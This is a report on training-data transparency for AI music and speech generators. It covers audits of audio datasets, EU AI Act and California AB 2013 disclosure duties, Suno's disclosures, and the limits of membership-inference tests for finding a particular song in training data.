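The audio questions cover consent much better than they cover music rights. One is whether the dataset may contain copyrighted material, and a compiler could answer "yes" without distinguishing the composition from the recording. None concerns ISRC or ISWC codes. A datasheet for songs would need to list the source platform, the owner of each right, any codes, and the processing steps that removed that information.

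A datasheet describes a dataset as a whole, so even a complete one would not let the label look up "Second Ferry". Gebru and colleagues also say they do not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains. Other people can check a datasheet's answers only if they have the data.

Dataset compilers also tend to answer the easier questions. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025), a study of public datasets of all kinds, found that their documentation covered uses most fully, followed by motivation. Collection and processing were covered worst, and often not at all. A musician would need details of both to learn where the audio came from and whether anyone had agreed to its use.

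### The "Sound Check" audit

Agnew and colleagues wrote their audio questions after trying to find the same information about existing datasets, a process they describe as "brute-force data diving". They searched a preprint server for papers uploaded between May 2023 and May 2024 on generative music and speech models. After sampling and screening, they had 157 papers that used audio data. Eight did not specify the data, so the review covered the other 149, which had used 175 datasets for training or evaluation.

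Two of the researchers independently classified each dataset, using the paper that introduced it and whatever they could find online. If neither was available, they downloaded the data.

| Content | Datasets | Hours | Scraped | Judged likely to infringe copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 61 | 74,139 | 36% | 33% |
| Speech | 80 | 573,522 | 24% | 20% |
| Other sounds | 31 | 37,178 | 32% | 35% |
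| Music and speech | 3 | 44 | 0% | 0% |

Overall, the compilers scraped about 30% of the datasets from websites, and the reviewers judged about 27% likely to infringe. These percentages count every dataset equally regardless of its length, so the Million Song Dataset counts as one of 61 even though it accounts for about two thirds of the music hours.

The infringement column records the reviewers' judgement about sources, not a legal finding. They counted every dataset with audio scraped from YouTube as likely to infringe, because much of what YouTube hosts is protected and its terms prohibit scraping. For datasets that only describe or link to music, they considered where users would get the audio. They therefore counted the Million Song Dataset, whose audio came from a shop that sold licences, but not the Free Music Archive dataset or MTG-Jamendo, whose music anyone can listen to and download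 for free.

This method can be too strict or too lenient. Some YouTube videos carry Creative Commons licences, and a research exception may cover some of the copying. But many Free Music Archive tracks have licences that bar commercial use, and being able to download a track for free does not give a company permission to build a paid product from it. A university might lawfully use a dataset that a company could not, and a single label per dataset cannot show this difference.

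The researchers then examined nine datasets closely. They started with the five largest and five most used datasets for each of music, speech and other sounds. They dropped those they could not access freely, those that overlapped with larger ones, and a few that were too small, too specialised or mostly untranscribed. This left AudioSet, Common Voice, VCTK, LibriVox, the Free Music Archive dataset, MTG-Jamendo, WavCaps, GigaSpeech and the Lakh MIDI Dataset, which contains digital scores. They analysed transcripts, read licences and listened to samples.

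Only Common Voice, VCTK and LibriVox allow almost any use. The other six contain material with terms that could restrict training or commercial use, often because of an earlier source. WavCaps includes sound effects that the BBC licenses only for non-commercial use, and GigaSpeech includes podcasts with similar restrictions. The Lakh dataset derives from a music database whose licence prohibits commercial use. A developer who reads only a dataset's own description could miss these terms.

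None of the nine datasets Agnew and colleagues examined documents the race, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation of the people in it. Only Common Voice and VCTK record age, only VCTK and LibriVox record accent, and Lakh, MTG-Jamendo and WavCaps document none of the eight attributes the researchers looked for. To estimate representation without this information, they counted words in transcripts. In every dataset except Common Voice, "man" appeared two to ten times as often as "woman". These counts measure what people talk or sing about, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not assess the speakers' demographics.

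Better demographic records could also expose people. Metadata in many of the datasets already reveals speakers' names, and the researchers found videos of children in AudioSet. A record that linked each clip to a name, an ethnicity and a disability would help someone find a particular person's voice. Compilers can reduce this risk by publishing only demographic totals for the whole dataset, which are enough to show who is missing.

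Outsiders can learn even less about data that researchers keep private. Of the 157 papers, 65 used at least one proprietary dataset. Together they used 77, and the owners never released 61 of these (79%), often without giving a reason.

Agnew and colleagues published the audit in October 2025, but its sample ends in May 2024, before the release of LAION-DISCO-12M, Sleeping-DISCO-9M and most of today's song generators. The sample consists of research papers, so it provides little information about companies such as Suno that do not publish their methods. The percentages describe what researchers used in 2023 and 2024, and commercial training data could look very different. The researchers also built a website where anyone can search the main datasets, but as with The Atlantic's tool, a match would not prove that a particular model used the recording.

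### Three levels of documentation for a song

A rightsholder who wants to find one song in a dataset needs a record of each file. Stober and Dornis proposed three levels of documentation in 2025. For audio from the web, they would require at least the source address, a timestamp and any metadata in the original file. For licensed or digitised music, they would add ISRC or ISWC codes. Where these codes are missing, the developer would compute audio fingerprints and match them against a public database such as AcoustID or MusicBrainz.

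These invented entries show what the three levels could look like for "Second Ferry".

| Level | Sample entry | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Address of the fan's lyric video; copied 14 March 2025; title "Second Ferry (lyrics)"; 3 minutes 42 seconds | Whether the video exists and contains the song, and perhaps whether the page carried a refusal on that date |
| Intermediate | ISRC of the label's recording; ISWC of Ilse and Dan's composition; file received from the distributor | Which recording and composition the codes identify |
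| Advanced | Fingerprint of the audio; matched to the label's release in MusicBrainz; 93% agreement | Whether the label's own file gives a matching fingerprint, if the developer publishes the fingerprint and names the software |

Datasets documented at the higher levels still need the basic one. The label could find its ISRC in a list of codes, but without an address and a date it could not tell whether the developer had ignored a refusal. If the dataset listed only the address of the lyric video, a search for the ISRC would find nothing. Ilse's best chance is to search for the ISWC, which should also lead her to cover versions if someone has linked each recording to the composition.

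The three levels also leave out permission and payment. A more useful entry would have a line for each right, such as "recording: licensed through the distributor; composition: no licence, text-and-data-mining exception". Ilse could then see which exception the developer relied on for her song and challenge it. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's description of the licence, because its text would probably remain private.

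*The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) is documented near the basic level. Its compilers labelled offensive content in Punjabi songs and published a YouTube address, start and end times, and song details for each segment, but no audio or lyrics. A musician can find the exact passage they used. The compilers do not mention recording when they accessed each video, and an entry is hard to check once its video disappears. Stober and Dornis note that a new download of AudioSet in 2023 recovered only about 84% of its main balanced training set.

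Some older music datasets don't meet even the basic level of documentation. GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 clips, came with so little information that a researcher later had to investigate its contents, partly by audio fingerprinting, and found repeated clips and wrong labels. He could do this because he had the audio, which outsiders do not have for a commercial corpus.

The documentation for large collections often only names the datasets they combine. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026), a corpus for training models that connect sound and text, also has a table of the clips and hours from each source at three stages of selection. The table lists 2,389 clips from the Dagstuhl ChoirSet in the initial archive, 1,426 in an intermediate selection and 890 in the final corpus. Someone who sang on those recordings can see from the table that the compilers kept about 37% of the clips, but not which ones.

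### What developers state about their models

MusicGen, a music generator that Meta released in 2023, has one of the better data statements. Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend it as an example because it gives the amount of music (about 20,000 hours), describes the music as licensed and names the sources. The model card for JASCO, a related model, names two stock music libraries, Shutterstock and Pond5, and Meta's own music programme.

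A musician who sells tracks through a stock library can learn from such a statement that Meta may have used their music, and can ask the library about its contract. But the statement does not list the tracks or indicate whether the musicians knew the library was licensing their work for AI training.

Stability AI says it trained the medium and large Stable Audio 3 models (2026) on licensed music from AudioSparx and Creative Commons recordings from Freesound, which it screened much as it had for Stable Audio Open. Modrzejewski and colleagues caution that describing a filtering procedure does not establish that Stability cleared every right.

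Most developers provide less. Modrzejewski and colleagues' October 2026 survey has 105 entries for music generation systems:

| Data described in the entry | Entries |
|---|---|
| Only undisclosed, in-house or web-collected data | 43 |
| Licensed or Creative Commons music | 20 |
| Public or synthetic datasets, including one entry with no information | 31 |
| None needed, because the method adds no training data | 11 |

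Excluding the last group, 43 of 94 entries (46%) have no identifiable source. The share is 5 of 22 (23%) among models that generate instrumental music from text and 38 of 72 (53%) among the rest, which include editing tools, live systems and generators of full songs with vocals. This difference may be partly because full-song generators need recordings with singing, and the major labels own many of the best-known ones.

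Developers who do not name a source often still give the size of the corpus. The survey lists 280,000 hours for Google's MusicLM, 340,000 hours for its Noise2Music and more than five million hours for Qwen-Music, all without an identifiable source. These figures help engineers compare models but do not help musicians find out whether their work was used.

The survey's broad "in-house" category could include music that a company commissioned and paid for, or files it collected without asking, so the 43 in-house entries are not evidence of 43 infringements. The 20 entries with licensed or open music are based on the developers' own statements, which nobody audited for the survey.

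Modrzejewski and colleagues recommend that developers state the source, number of hours and licence of each part of their training data. This summary would fit on a page, and a developer that tracks its sources would already have the information. Outsiders could use it to compare developers, and rightsholders could see whom to ask, but it would not be detailed enough to answer questions about individual songs.

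### Why developers stay silent

Legal risk is probably the strongest reason developers don't list the works they trained on. A rightsholder usually has to show that a developer copied a particular work, and a public list would supply much of that evidence. At the US maximum of $150,000 in statutory damages per work, a list of 1,000 infringed recordings could support claims of up to $150 million. Not publishing a list can also defeat a weaker claimant. The Hungarian publisher suing Google may get no ruling on training because it could not show that Google had used its articles.

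Companies also treat their choice of data as a trade secret, since the mix of genres, languages and recording quality affects how a model sounds. A list of sources could also show competitors which catalogues were worth licensing. But the Qwen Team published details of its filters and training stages that would be useful to a competitor, while leaving out where the music came from, so trade secrecy does not fully explain why sources go undisclosed.

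Some audio is hard to document. Stober and Dornis point out that files from CDs or recorded broadcasts often have no metadata that leads to an owner, and matching millions of them would take work. Audio from the web is easier to document, because a developer needs each file's address to download it and only has to keep that address. At 200 bytes per entry, a list of 100 million songs would occupy 20 gigabytes, while the songs themselves, roughly five million hours of audio, would take about 288,000 gigabytes at a common MP3 quality. Yu and Yang, a team of two, documented all 26 of their sources.

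Disclosure can also bring criticism that companies avoid by staying silent, as it did for the compilers of the public link lists. Voluntary disclosure will therefore probably come mainly from developers who use licensed or open music, and musicians can conclude little from other developers' silence.

### Arguments over itemised lists

The main argument for listing every recording is that neither Ilse, Dan nor the label could find "Second Ferry" in anything less detailed. Stober and Dornis argue that rightsholders cannot enforce refusals or seek compensation without knowing what a developer used. They add that developers need good records to show they acted in good faith and to reduce memorisation. Researchers could also use a list to test whether a model tends to reproduce songs that appear many times in its training data.

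Developers object that publishing a list could lead to lawsuits, but the people who would sue are those the list is meant to inform, so this gives the public little reason to accept secrecy. A better objection is that publishing web addresses makes a corpus easier to copy. Other developers could use a list of 100 million YouTube links, which would be much larger than LAION-DISCO-12M, to download the same music without permission. Publishing ISRCs instead would largely avoid this, but would leave out recordings without codes, including fans' uploads.

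An itemised list of speech recordings could harm the people it is meant to protect. A podcast guest might want to know whether a company used their interview, but might not want a public entry connecting their name to an hour of clean audio, which is more than enough to clone their voice. A developer could instead let people search for their own recordings without publishing the whole list.

A search service could work for music too. The label would submit its recording, and the developer would compare its fingerprint with those of the training files. This would find the lyric video without revealing addresses or the rest of the catalogue, and a limit on searches would make it harder for competitors to reconstruct the corpus. But if the search found no match for "Second Ferry", the label would have to trust that the search covered every file the developer had ever trained on, including deleted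 ones.

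## What the law requires developers to disclose

Two laws require AI developers to publish information about their training data. The duty in the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, so it probably doesn't cover most song generators. California's AB 2013 applies to almost any generative AI service that Californians can use. Developers can comply with either law without naming any songs.

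### Two copyright duties in the AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. These duties also apply to companies based outside the EU if they offer the model there. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements but not from these two duties.

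Developers do not have to publish the copyright policy itself. The Act's voluntary code of practice sets out what the policy should contain. Signatories promise to respect robots.txt, not to bypass technical protection when they crawl the web, to avoid websites that courts or authorities have found to infringe persistently, to take steps against infringing outputs, and to name a contact for rightsholders' complaints. The label could write to that contact about "Second Ferry", but the company itself would decide the complaint.

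Companies can choose to sign only some chapters of the code. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) notes that the developer xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not the one on transparency. The code also warns, in a passage quoted by Morrison Foerster, that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights", and the Munich court held that disclosure does not replace permission.

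### Whether a music or speech generator is covered

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is presumed general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Language includes speech and sung lyrics, so a song generator trained above that threshold meets both conditions.

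However, the presumption fails if the model can do only a narrow set of tasks well. The Commission's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that can only make music from text prompts that include lyrics, which it does not consider general-purpose. It reaches the same result for a model that only reads text aloud and for one that only makes sound effects. Suno's song models and dedicated speech generators are therefore probably outside both duties, even though Suno relied on the summary duty in its Munich defence.

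The guidelines do not bind courts, and rightsholders have grounds to challenge the example. The Act's preamble lists audio alongside text, images and video as content that a typical general-purpose model can flexibly generate. The Commission also accepts that image generators may qualify because they can produce a wide range of pictures, and a song generator can produce a wide range of music. The Commission favours language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which distinguishes chatbots from song generators but does not explain why image generators may qualify when song generators do not.

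Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* (2025) interprets the music example as a model whose users must supply the lyrics. The same classification would probably apply to a service that passes requests to a separate lyric-writing model. A single model that wrote the lyrics, sang them and discussed them with the user would be harder to call narrow.

Providers of general-purpose assistants that handle sound must include audio in their summaries of training data. Google would therefore have to summarize the speech and music used to train its Gemini models, but probably not the training data of its music generator, Lyria 3. A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model on voice recordings normally becomes a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, it has to disclose only the data it added.

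### The summary template

Providers must fill in a template that the Commission published in July 2025. They have to post the result on their website, and wherever they distribute the model, by the time they release it in the EU. It covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets different levels of detail for different sources:

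| Field | What the provider must state | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of audio | Under 10,000 hours, 10,000 to 1 million, or over 1 million | General description of the content, such as music or podcasts |
| Public datasets | Name and link of each large dataset | "Large" means over 3% of all the public data used of that type; the rest need only a general description |
| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data | No names of licensors or works |
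| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known | General description of the others |
| Scraped data | Crawlers, their behaviour, collection dates, kinds of site and main domain names | Top 10% of domains by amount of content; smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000, whichever is lower |
| User data | Whether it trained on data from users of the model or of its other services | General description of the services |
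| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated training data | Names of general-purpose models on the market; information about any others |
| Opt-outs | Which measures and protocols it uses to respect them | Description only |

The ranges for audio are too broad to distinguish between the large music developers. StepAudio, WanSong and Qwen-Music would all fall in the top range, since their developers each report at least five million hours. The Commission excludes sound in videos from the audio field, so a developer that trains on whole music videos reports them as video.

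The 3% rule lets developers leave unnamed some datasets that matter a great deal to the people in them. If a developer used a million hours of audio from public datasets, it would have to name only those with more than 30,000 hours. It could cover the Free Music Archive dataset, which has roughly 8,000 hours, with a general description.

The Commission asks for little disclosure about licensed data on the grounds that the rightsholders are parties to the contracts and already know about them. That is true of a label that signs a deal, but often not of performers or of songwriters whose society signed for them. People in Dan's or Ilse's position can therefore learn from the template only that the developer ticked a box marked "audio".

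The field for synthetic data could reveal more. It covers training directly on another model's output, including distillation and the use of output from the provider's own unreleased models. If Suno's v6 were a general-purpose model, Suno would have to state whether it trained v6 on songs generated by older models, the central question in the labels' second lawsuit.

### What the label could learn about "Second Ferry"

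If a developer trained a general-purpose assistant on the song and filled in the template honestly, what the label could learn would depend on where the developer got the audio.

| Source of the copy | What the summary would show | What the label could do next |
|---|---|---|
| The fan's lyric video, collected by the developer's crawler | Probably "youtube.com" | Very little, since the domain holds a vast number of videos |
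| The same video, found through LAION-DISCO-12M | The dataset's name, if the developer reports it as a public dataset | Search the list for the song |
| The label's own website | The domain name, if the site supplied enough content | Ask the developer whether it used the site |
| A licence from the distributor | That the developer has licensed audio | Check its own contract |
| A user's upload to the assistant | That the developer trained on user data | Very little |

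The template is unclear about where a developer should report a list of links. The field for public datasets covers collections that a third party compiled and anyone can download whole. Anyone can download LAION-DISCO-12M as a list, but the developer has to fetch the music from YouTube, which looks more like scraping. The developer must choose the most relevant category and report the data only there. If it chose scraping, a record label would see YouTube named but would have no dataset to search.

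When a summary leaves out a domain, the Commission recommends that the developer tell rightsholders, on request, whether it scraped and used protected content from that site. This could help a label find out whether the developer used content from the label's own website, if the developer agrees to answer. A truthful "yes" about youtube.com, however, would not show whether the developer used a particular song.

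The opt-out field helps a label more with the developer's next model than with the one already trained. If the developer states that it follows robots.txt and checks no registry of recordings, the label knows that a refusal in robots.txt would have an effect, that one in a registry would not, and that neither would cover the fan's page.

### Deadlines and enforcement

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models that were on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may omit information that they cannot recover despite their best efforts, or that would take disproportionate work to recover, but they must state and justify each gap.

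The Commission counts everything a company develops from the same large initial training run as one model. Bird & Bird concludes that the later deadline covers such a model throughout its life. On that reading, a company could keep adding recordings to a model released in early 2025 and publish nothing until August 2027.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened a complaint tool for any person or company (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026).

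The label could use that tool to report a missing or evasive summary, but not to find out whether a provider used "Second Ferry". The AI Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template properly and does not investigate whether the provider used a particular work. For that, the Commission refers rightsholders to mediation and the courts. The office may also struggle to check many summaries closely. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the task.

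### The summaries published so far

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for published summaries and found four, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The five documents cover four language models (SmolLM3, Apertus, Bielik and Phi-4) and an image generator (Bria 3.2). None describes a model built to generate music or speech.

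Blankvoort and colleagues graded each document on 242 points for transparency (how clearly and completely it filled in the template) and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Apertus, from a Swiss public initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the template's question about scraped public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

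Bria's result is the most relevant to licensed music. Bria trained only on licensed data, so it had few fields to fill in, and it scored 95% for usefulness. The score measures how well a provider answered the questions that applied to it. A song generator trained entirely on licensed catalogues could score just as well while leaving every songwriter in those catalogues uninformed.

### California's AB 2013

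California's AB 2013 is not limited to general-purpose systems, so it covers song and speech generators. Since 1 January 2026, developers must post on their websites a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative system that is publicly available to Californians. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) cites a court's description of twelve topics that the summary must address. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number and kind of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The statute itself sets no penalty.

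Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* for its music models lists the sources of their training data as users' content, data on users' activity, "certain other licensed content" and some technical material, and reports a total of more than 100 million music files. It does not name any songs, labels, partners or websites. It says the recordings may be in the public domain, open source or protected by intellectual property, which is true of almost any recording.

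Suno's disclosure is hard to reconcile with what the company has said elsewhere. Suno admitted in the Munich case that it took songs from YouTube between 2023 and 2024. The disclosure gives 2023 as the start of the company's data collection but names neither YouTube nor the open internet as a source of music. Suno might reply that the disclosure describes only its current, licensed models, but it has not dated the document or listed the versions it covers, so readers cannot tell whether that is true.

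In the dispute over v6, Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the model's user data consists of preferences. In its disclosure, Suno lists users' content separately from data on their activity, and states that it uses synthetic data. Users' content probably includes the songs they generate, since Suno's terms license those too. This suggests that Suno has trained some models on generated songs, but not that v6 is one of them.

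Suno described its speech models more openly in its *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)*, which states that it trained models such as Bark, its speech generator, on millions of public audio files from other companies' websites. Suno says it respected paywalls and passwords. YouTube's rolling cipher is neither a paywall nor a password, so this statement would not rule out stream ripping. Suno also says that publicly available recordings fall outside California's definition of personal information. A podcast guest whose voice is in the data would have a stronger position under EU data-protection law.

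Other speech developers vary in how much detail they disclose. The *TTS Technical Note* from the German company botario lists each public dataset behind its speech services with a link, a description and a licence, including one dataset of 150,000 hours. ElevenLabs states in its privacy policy that it trains on publicly available or third-party information where the law allows. That policy is not an AB 2013 statement, but a speaker who read it would learn almost nothing about where the voices came from.

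### The challenge to the Californian law

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general in December 2025 to block AB 2013. It argues that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and that forcing it to disclose that choice takes its property without compensation. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports that the company also calls the law unconstitutionally vague. xAI also challenges the law under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

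On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law, AB 2013, while xAI's challenge to it continues, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) explains that he found xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. That summer, the policy group CAIDP expected a ruling on the appeal later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

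Suno's statement shows why both sides have a point about the law's vagueness. As xAI complains, developers cannot tell from the phrase "high-level summary" how precisely they must describe their sources. But the same phrase lets a developer write "certain other licensed content" and argue that it has complied, so it is hard to identify any secret the law has forced a developer to disclose so far.

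### Proposals for disclosure on request

In the United States, the proposed TRAIN Act would let copyright owners who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work get a subpoena from a court clerk without first filing a lawsuit. The developer would have to hand over copies of the works, or records that identify them with certainty. If it failed to comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work unless the developer proved otherwise. Senator Peter Welch introduced the bill in 2024 and again, with support from both parties, in July 2025.

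This would be far more useful to the small label than any published summary, because the label could ask about a single recording and keep the answer as evidence. But the answer would depend on how the developer searched, since a search by ISRC alone would miss the fan's lyric video. Ilse and Dan could make their own requests about the composition, but the developer might not be able to trace it to its recordings. Even a successful request would not settle whether the training was fair use.

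The bill still appears to be pending and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The European Parliament went further in a resolution of March 2026. It called for developers to itemise the protected works they use, and said that those who do not meet their transparency duties should be presumed to have used such works unless they show otherwise. The resolution is non-legislative, so it changes no one's obligations. Only the Commission can propose such a law, and it has since gone no further than consulting on copyright.

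### Itemised disclosure against trade secrets and cost

Organisations representing authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected the EU's code, guidelines and template within a week of the template's release, in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025). CEPIC's *A missed opportunity to enforce meaningful transparency obligations* says the template has too little detail to show rightsholders what is in a dataset. Creators' representatives told Euronews (2025) that the Commission could instead require AI companies to negotiate collective licences. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Act leaves copyright law unaffected.

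The Commission defends its template mainly on legal grounds. The Act requires a "summary", which its preamble says should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", so the Commission argues that it had no power to demand a list of works. That is a fair reading of the text, and it means that critics of the template are really objecting to the Act, since requiring a list of songs would need new legislation.

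The trade-secret objection is strongest against disclosing the mix of music in a corpus, which the template doesn't require, but even a total can be sensitive. In May 2026 Suno asked a US court to seal the exact number of audio files it had trained on, arguing that rivals could use it as a benchmark, according to The AI Musicpreneur's *AI Music News* (2026). Suno seems less concerned about a rounded figure, since it has published "over 100 million". A competitor would learn almost nothing from knowing whether "Second Ferry" is one of those files. A duty to answer owners individually would therefore meet most of this objection, especially if requests were limited.

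The strength of the objection about cost depends on how the developer works. The note from botario shows that a company using packaged public datasets can list them all with little effort, but the note doesn't list individual recordings. Answering requests about single songs would mean searching the audio and checking that each claimant owns the song, which is harder to automate. A developer that had deleted its files or addresses might be unable to answer.

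A presumption of use would put the risk of missing records on the developer, which would give companies a strong reason to keep an index from the start. But it could be harsh on a small research group that lost its records innocently, and it would invite claims from people whose songs were never used. A workable rule might apply the presumption only to models trained after it took effect, when developers would know which records to keep.

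The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California's law, argues that the public needs to know how companies build systems that shape the information people see. A summary of sources serves that purpose reasonably well, and an itemised list would add little for most readers. Musicians need precise information about a few works, so a law written to inform the public may not serve them.

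The EU would also have to change which developers its rules cover. If lawmakers amended the existing rules for general-purpose models to require itemised disclosure of training data, and the Commission kept its current reading of which models count as general-purpose, the requirement would apply to music used to train a chatbot but not to music used to train a dedicated song generator.

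## Testing a model for traces of its training data

Since developers disclose so little, the label behind "Second Ferry" might look for evidence in the model. The tests it can run depend on its access to the model. Anyone can send text to Suno and get songs back, and researchers call this black-box access. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, as Stability did for Stable Audio Open, outsiders can also run their own recordings through the model and measure how well it predicts them. Some methods also need the training data, so only the developer can use them.

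### Membership inference

Membership inference means testing whether a particular recording was in a model's training set. Models tend to have slightly lower prediction error on recordings they trained on than on other recordings. The simplest test measures the model's error on the recording and classifies it as training data if the error is below a chosen threshold.

Two rates describe how well such a test works. The true-positive rate is the share of training recordings that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other recordings that it flags by mistake. A looser threshold for flagging raises both. Researchers also report a score called AUC, the probability that the test rates a random training recording as more likely to be training data than a random other recording. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

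*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun et al., 2025) reports the results of six tests on each of four open models. The table gives the best result for each model at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Model | Training data | Training items detected |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | About 4,000 hours of audio | 1.4% |
| FIGARO | 176,000 digital scores | 1.2% |
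| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours of audio | 3.5% |
| TANGO | 46,000 ten-second clips | 16.7% |

Random guessing would detect 1%. Only TANGO, which was trained on by far the least audio, gave a usable signal. Commercial song generators train on as many as 100 million songs, so the signal for a typical track is probably even weaker, although a hit with many copies in the data could be easier to detect.

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (Chow, Samiullah and colleagues, 2025) reports no better results on MuseGAN, an older model that writes digital scores. Chow and colleagues overtrained one version on a tenth of the data to make detection easier, but their test found only 11% of its training pieces, against 50% for the normal version. They describe this as a worse result, but both figures are what guessing would give, because training pieces made up about 10%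 of the pieces they tested on the overtrained version and about half of those they tested on the normal one.

*Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation* (2026) instead measures how much disturbance it takes to spoil the model's version of a track. Training tracks should withstand more than other tracks. The test requires access to the model's internal states, which Suno and Udio do not provide.

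### The black-box audit of May 2026

*Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test meant to work without inside access to the generator. An auditor uses software to caption a track, then gives the caption to the generator. Another program converts the original track and the generated one into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise how each sounds. A classifier then compares the two embeddings to predict whether the generator trained on the original. In theory, a generator's output will be closer to the original if it trained on that track. The auditor trains the classifier using other generators whose training data is public.

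Liu and colleagues used three generators (AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and Mustango) and about 1,000 training tracks for each. For comparison, they made similar tracks that the generators had not trained on by giving the training tracks' captions to a fourth generator, Jam. In each run they trained the classifier on two generators and tested it on the third. Of the five kinds of embedding they compared, the best came from DAC, a neural audio codec, which compresses sound into sequences of numbers.

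| Generator tested | Accuracy | False-positive rate | Training tracks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Mustango | 97.1% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| Stable Audio Open | 98.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% |

These results are surprisingly good, given that Proboszcz and colleagues could barely beat guessing on AudioLDM2 even with access to the model's internals. The comparison tracks could explain the difference. The training tracks were existing recordings, while Jam made all the comparison tracks, so a classifier could score well just by recognising AI-generated audio. DAC embeddings capture fine acoustic detail rather than melody or harmony, which fits this explanation. When Liu and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to rate the musical similarity of each pair for Stable Audio Open, the training pairs averaged 7.44 out of 10, only slightly above the others at 6.94. They concede that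 part of the signal may depend on how they made the comparison tracks.

The Stable Audio Open result has another problem. Liu and colleagues say they used only documented training tracks, but they describe sampling them from the Free Music Archive dataset and do not mention that Stability trained on only about 13% of it. If they sampled from the whole dataset, about 870 of their 1,000 "training" tracks were never in the training set, and the classifier could not have reached 98.6% by detecting which tracks the model was trained on.

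A convincing version of the audit would use real recordings that the generator cannot have trained on, such as music released after the model. The two groups of recordings would also have to be alike in other ways. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied two models that analyse audio rather than generate it. On LibriSpeech, an audiobook dataset, a membership test reached an AUC of 93.8%, but a simple classifier that never used the model reached 99.8% because the official training and test recordings sound different. On two datasets without such differences, the membership tests scored between 49% and 52%.

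Dong and colleagues also replaced the speakers in one dataset with a synthetic voice reading the same words. The AUC fell from 62–68% to about 50%. This suggests that the models retained little, and only the combination of a voice and its words. If so, Dan could not test for his podcast interview with a transcript alone. The evidence is limited because the training and test recordings in that dataset also differed somewhat in sound.

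### Why most flagged tracks could be false alarms

Suppose a distributor tests 10,000 tracks, and the developer trained on 100 of them. The test detects 30% of training tracks with a false-positive rate of 1%, which is better than any result in Proboszcz and colleagues' study. It flags 30 of the 100 training tracks and 99 of the other 9,900, so only 23% of the 129 flagged tracks were in the training set. It misses the other 70 training tracks.

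The result changes greatly with the number of tracks that the developer used:

| Tracks used, out of 10,000 | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True hits | False hits | Flagged tracks that were used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 1% | 30 | 99 | 23% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.9% | 99 | 188 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 1% | 300 | 90 | 77% |
| 5,000 | 30% | 1% | 1,500 | 50 | 97% |

The second row uses the rates that Liu and colleagues reported for Stable Audio Open. Even if their 98.6% accuracy were genuine, two thirds of the distributor's flagged tracks would be false alarms. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on a set in which half the tracks came from the training data, as in the last row.

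The same arithmetic applies to one song. A positive result from the 30% test multiplies the odds that the developer used "Second Ferry" by 30. This would raise the label's estimate of that chance from 1% to 23%, or from 50% to 97%. A negative result changes the estimate much less, lowering 50% to 41%. A positive result is therefore most convincing when the label already has good reason to suspect the developer, for example because the developer has admitted collecting most of the music on the open internet.

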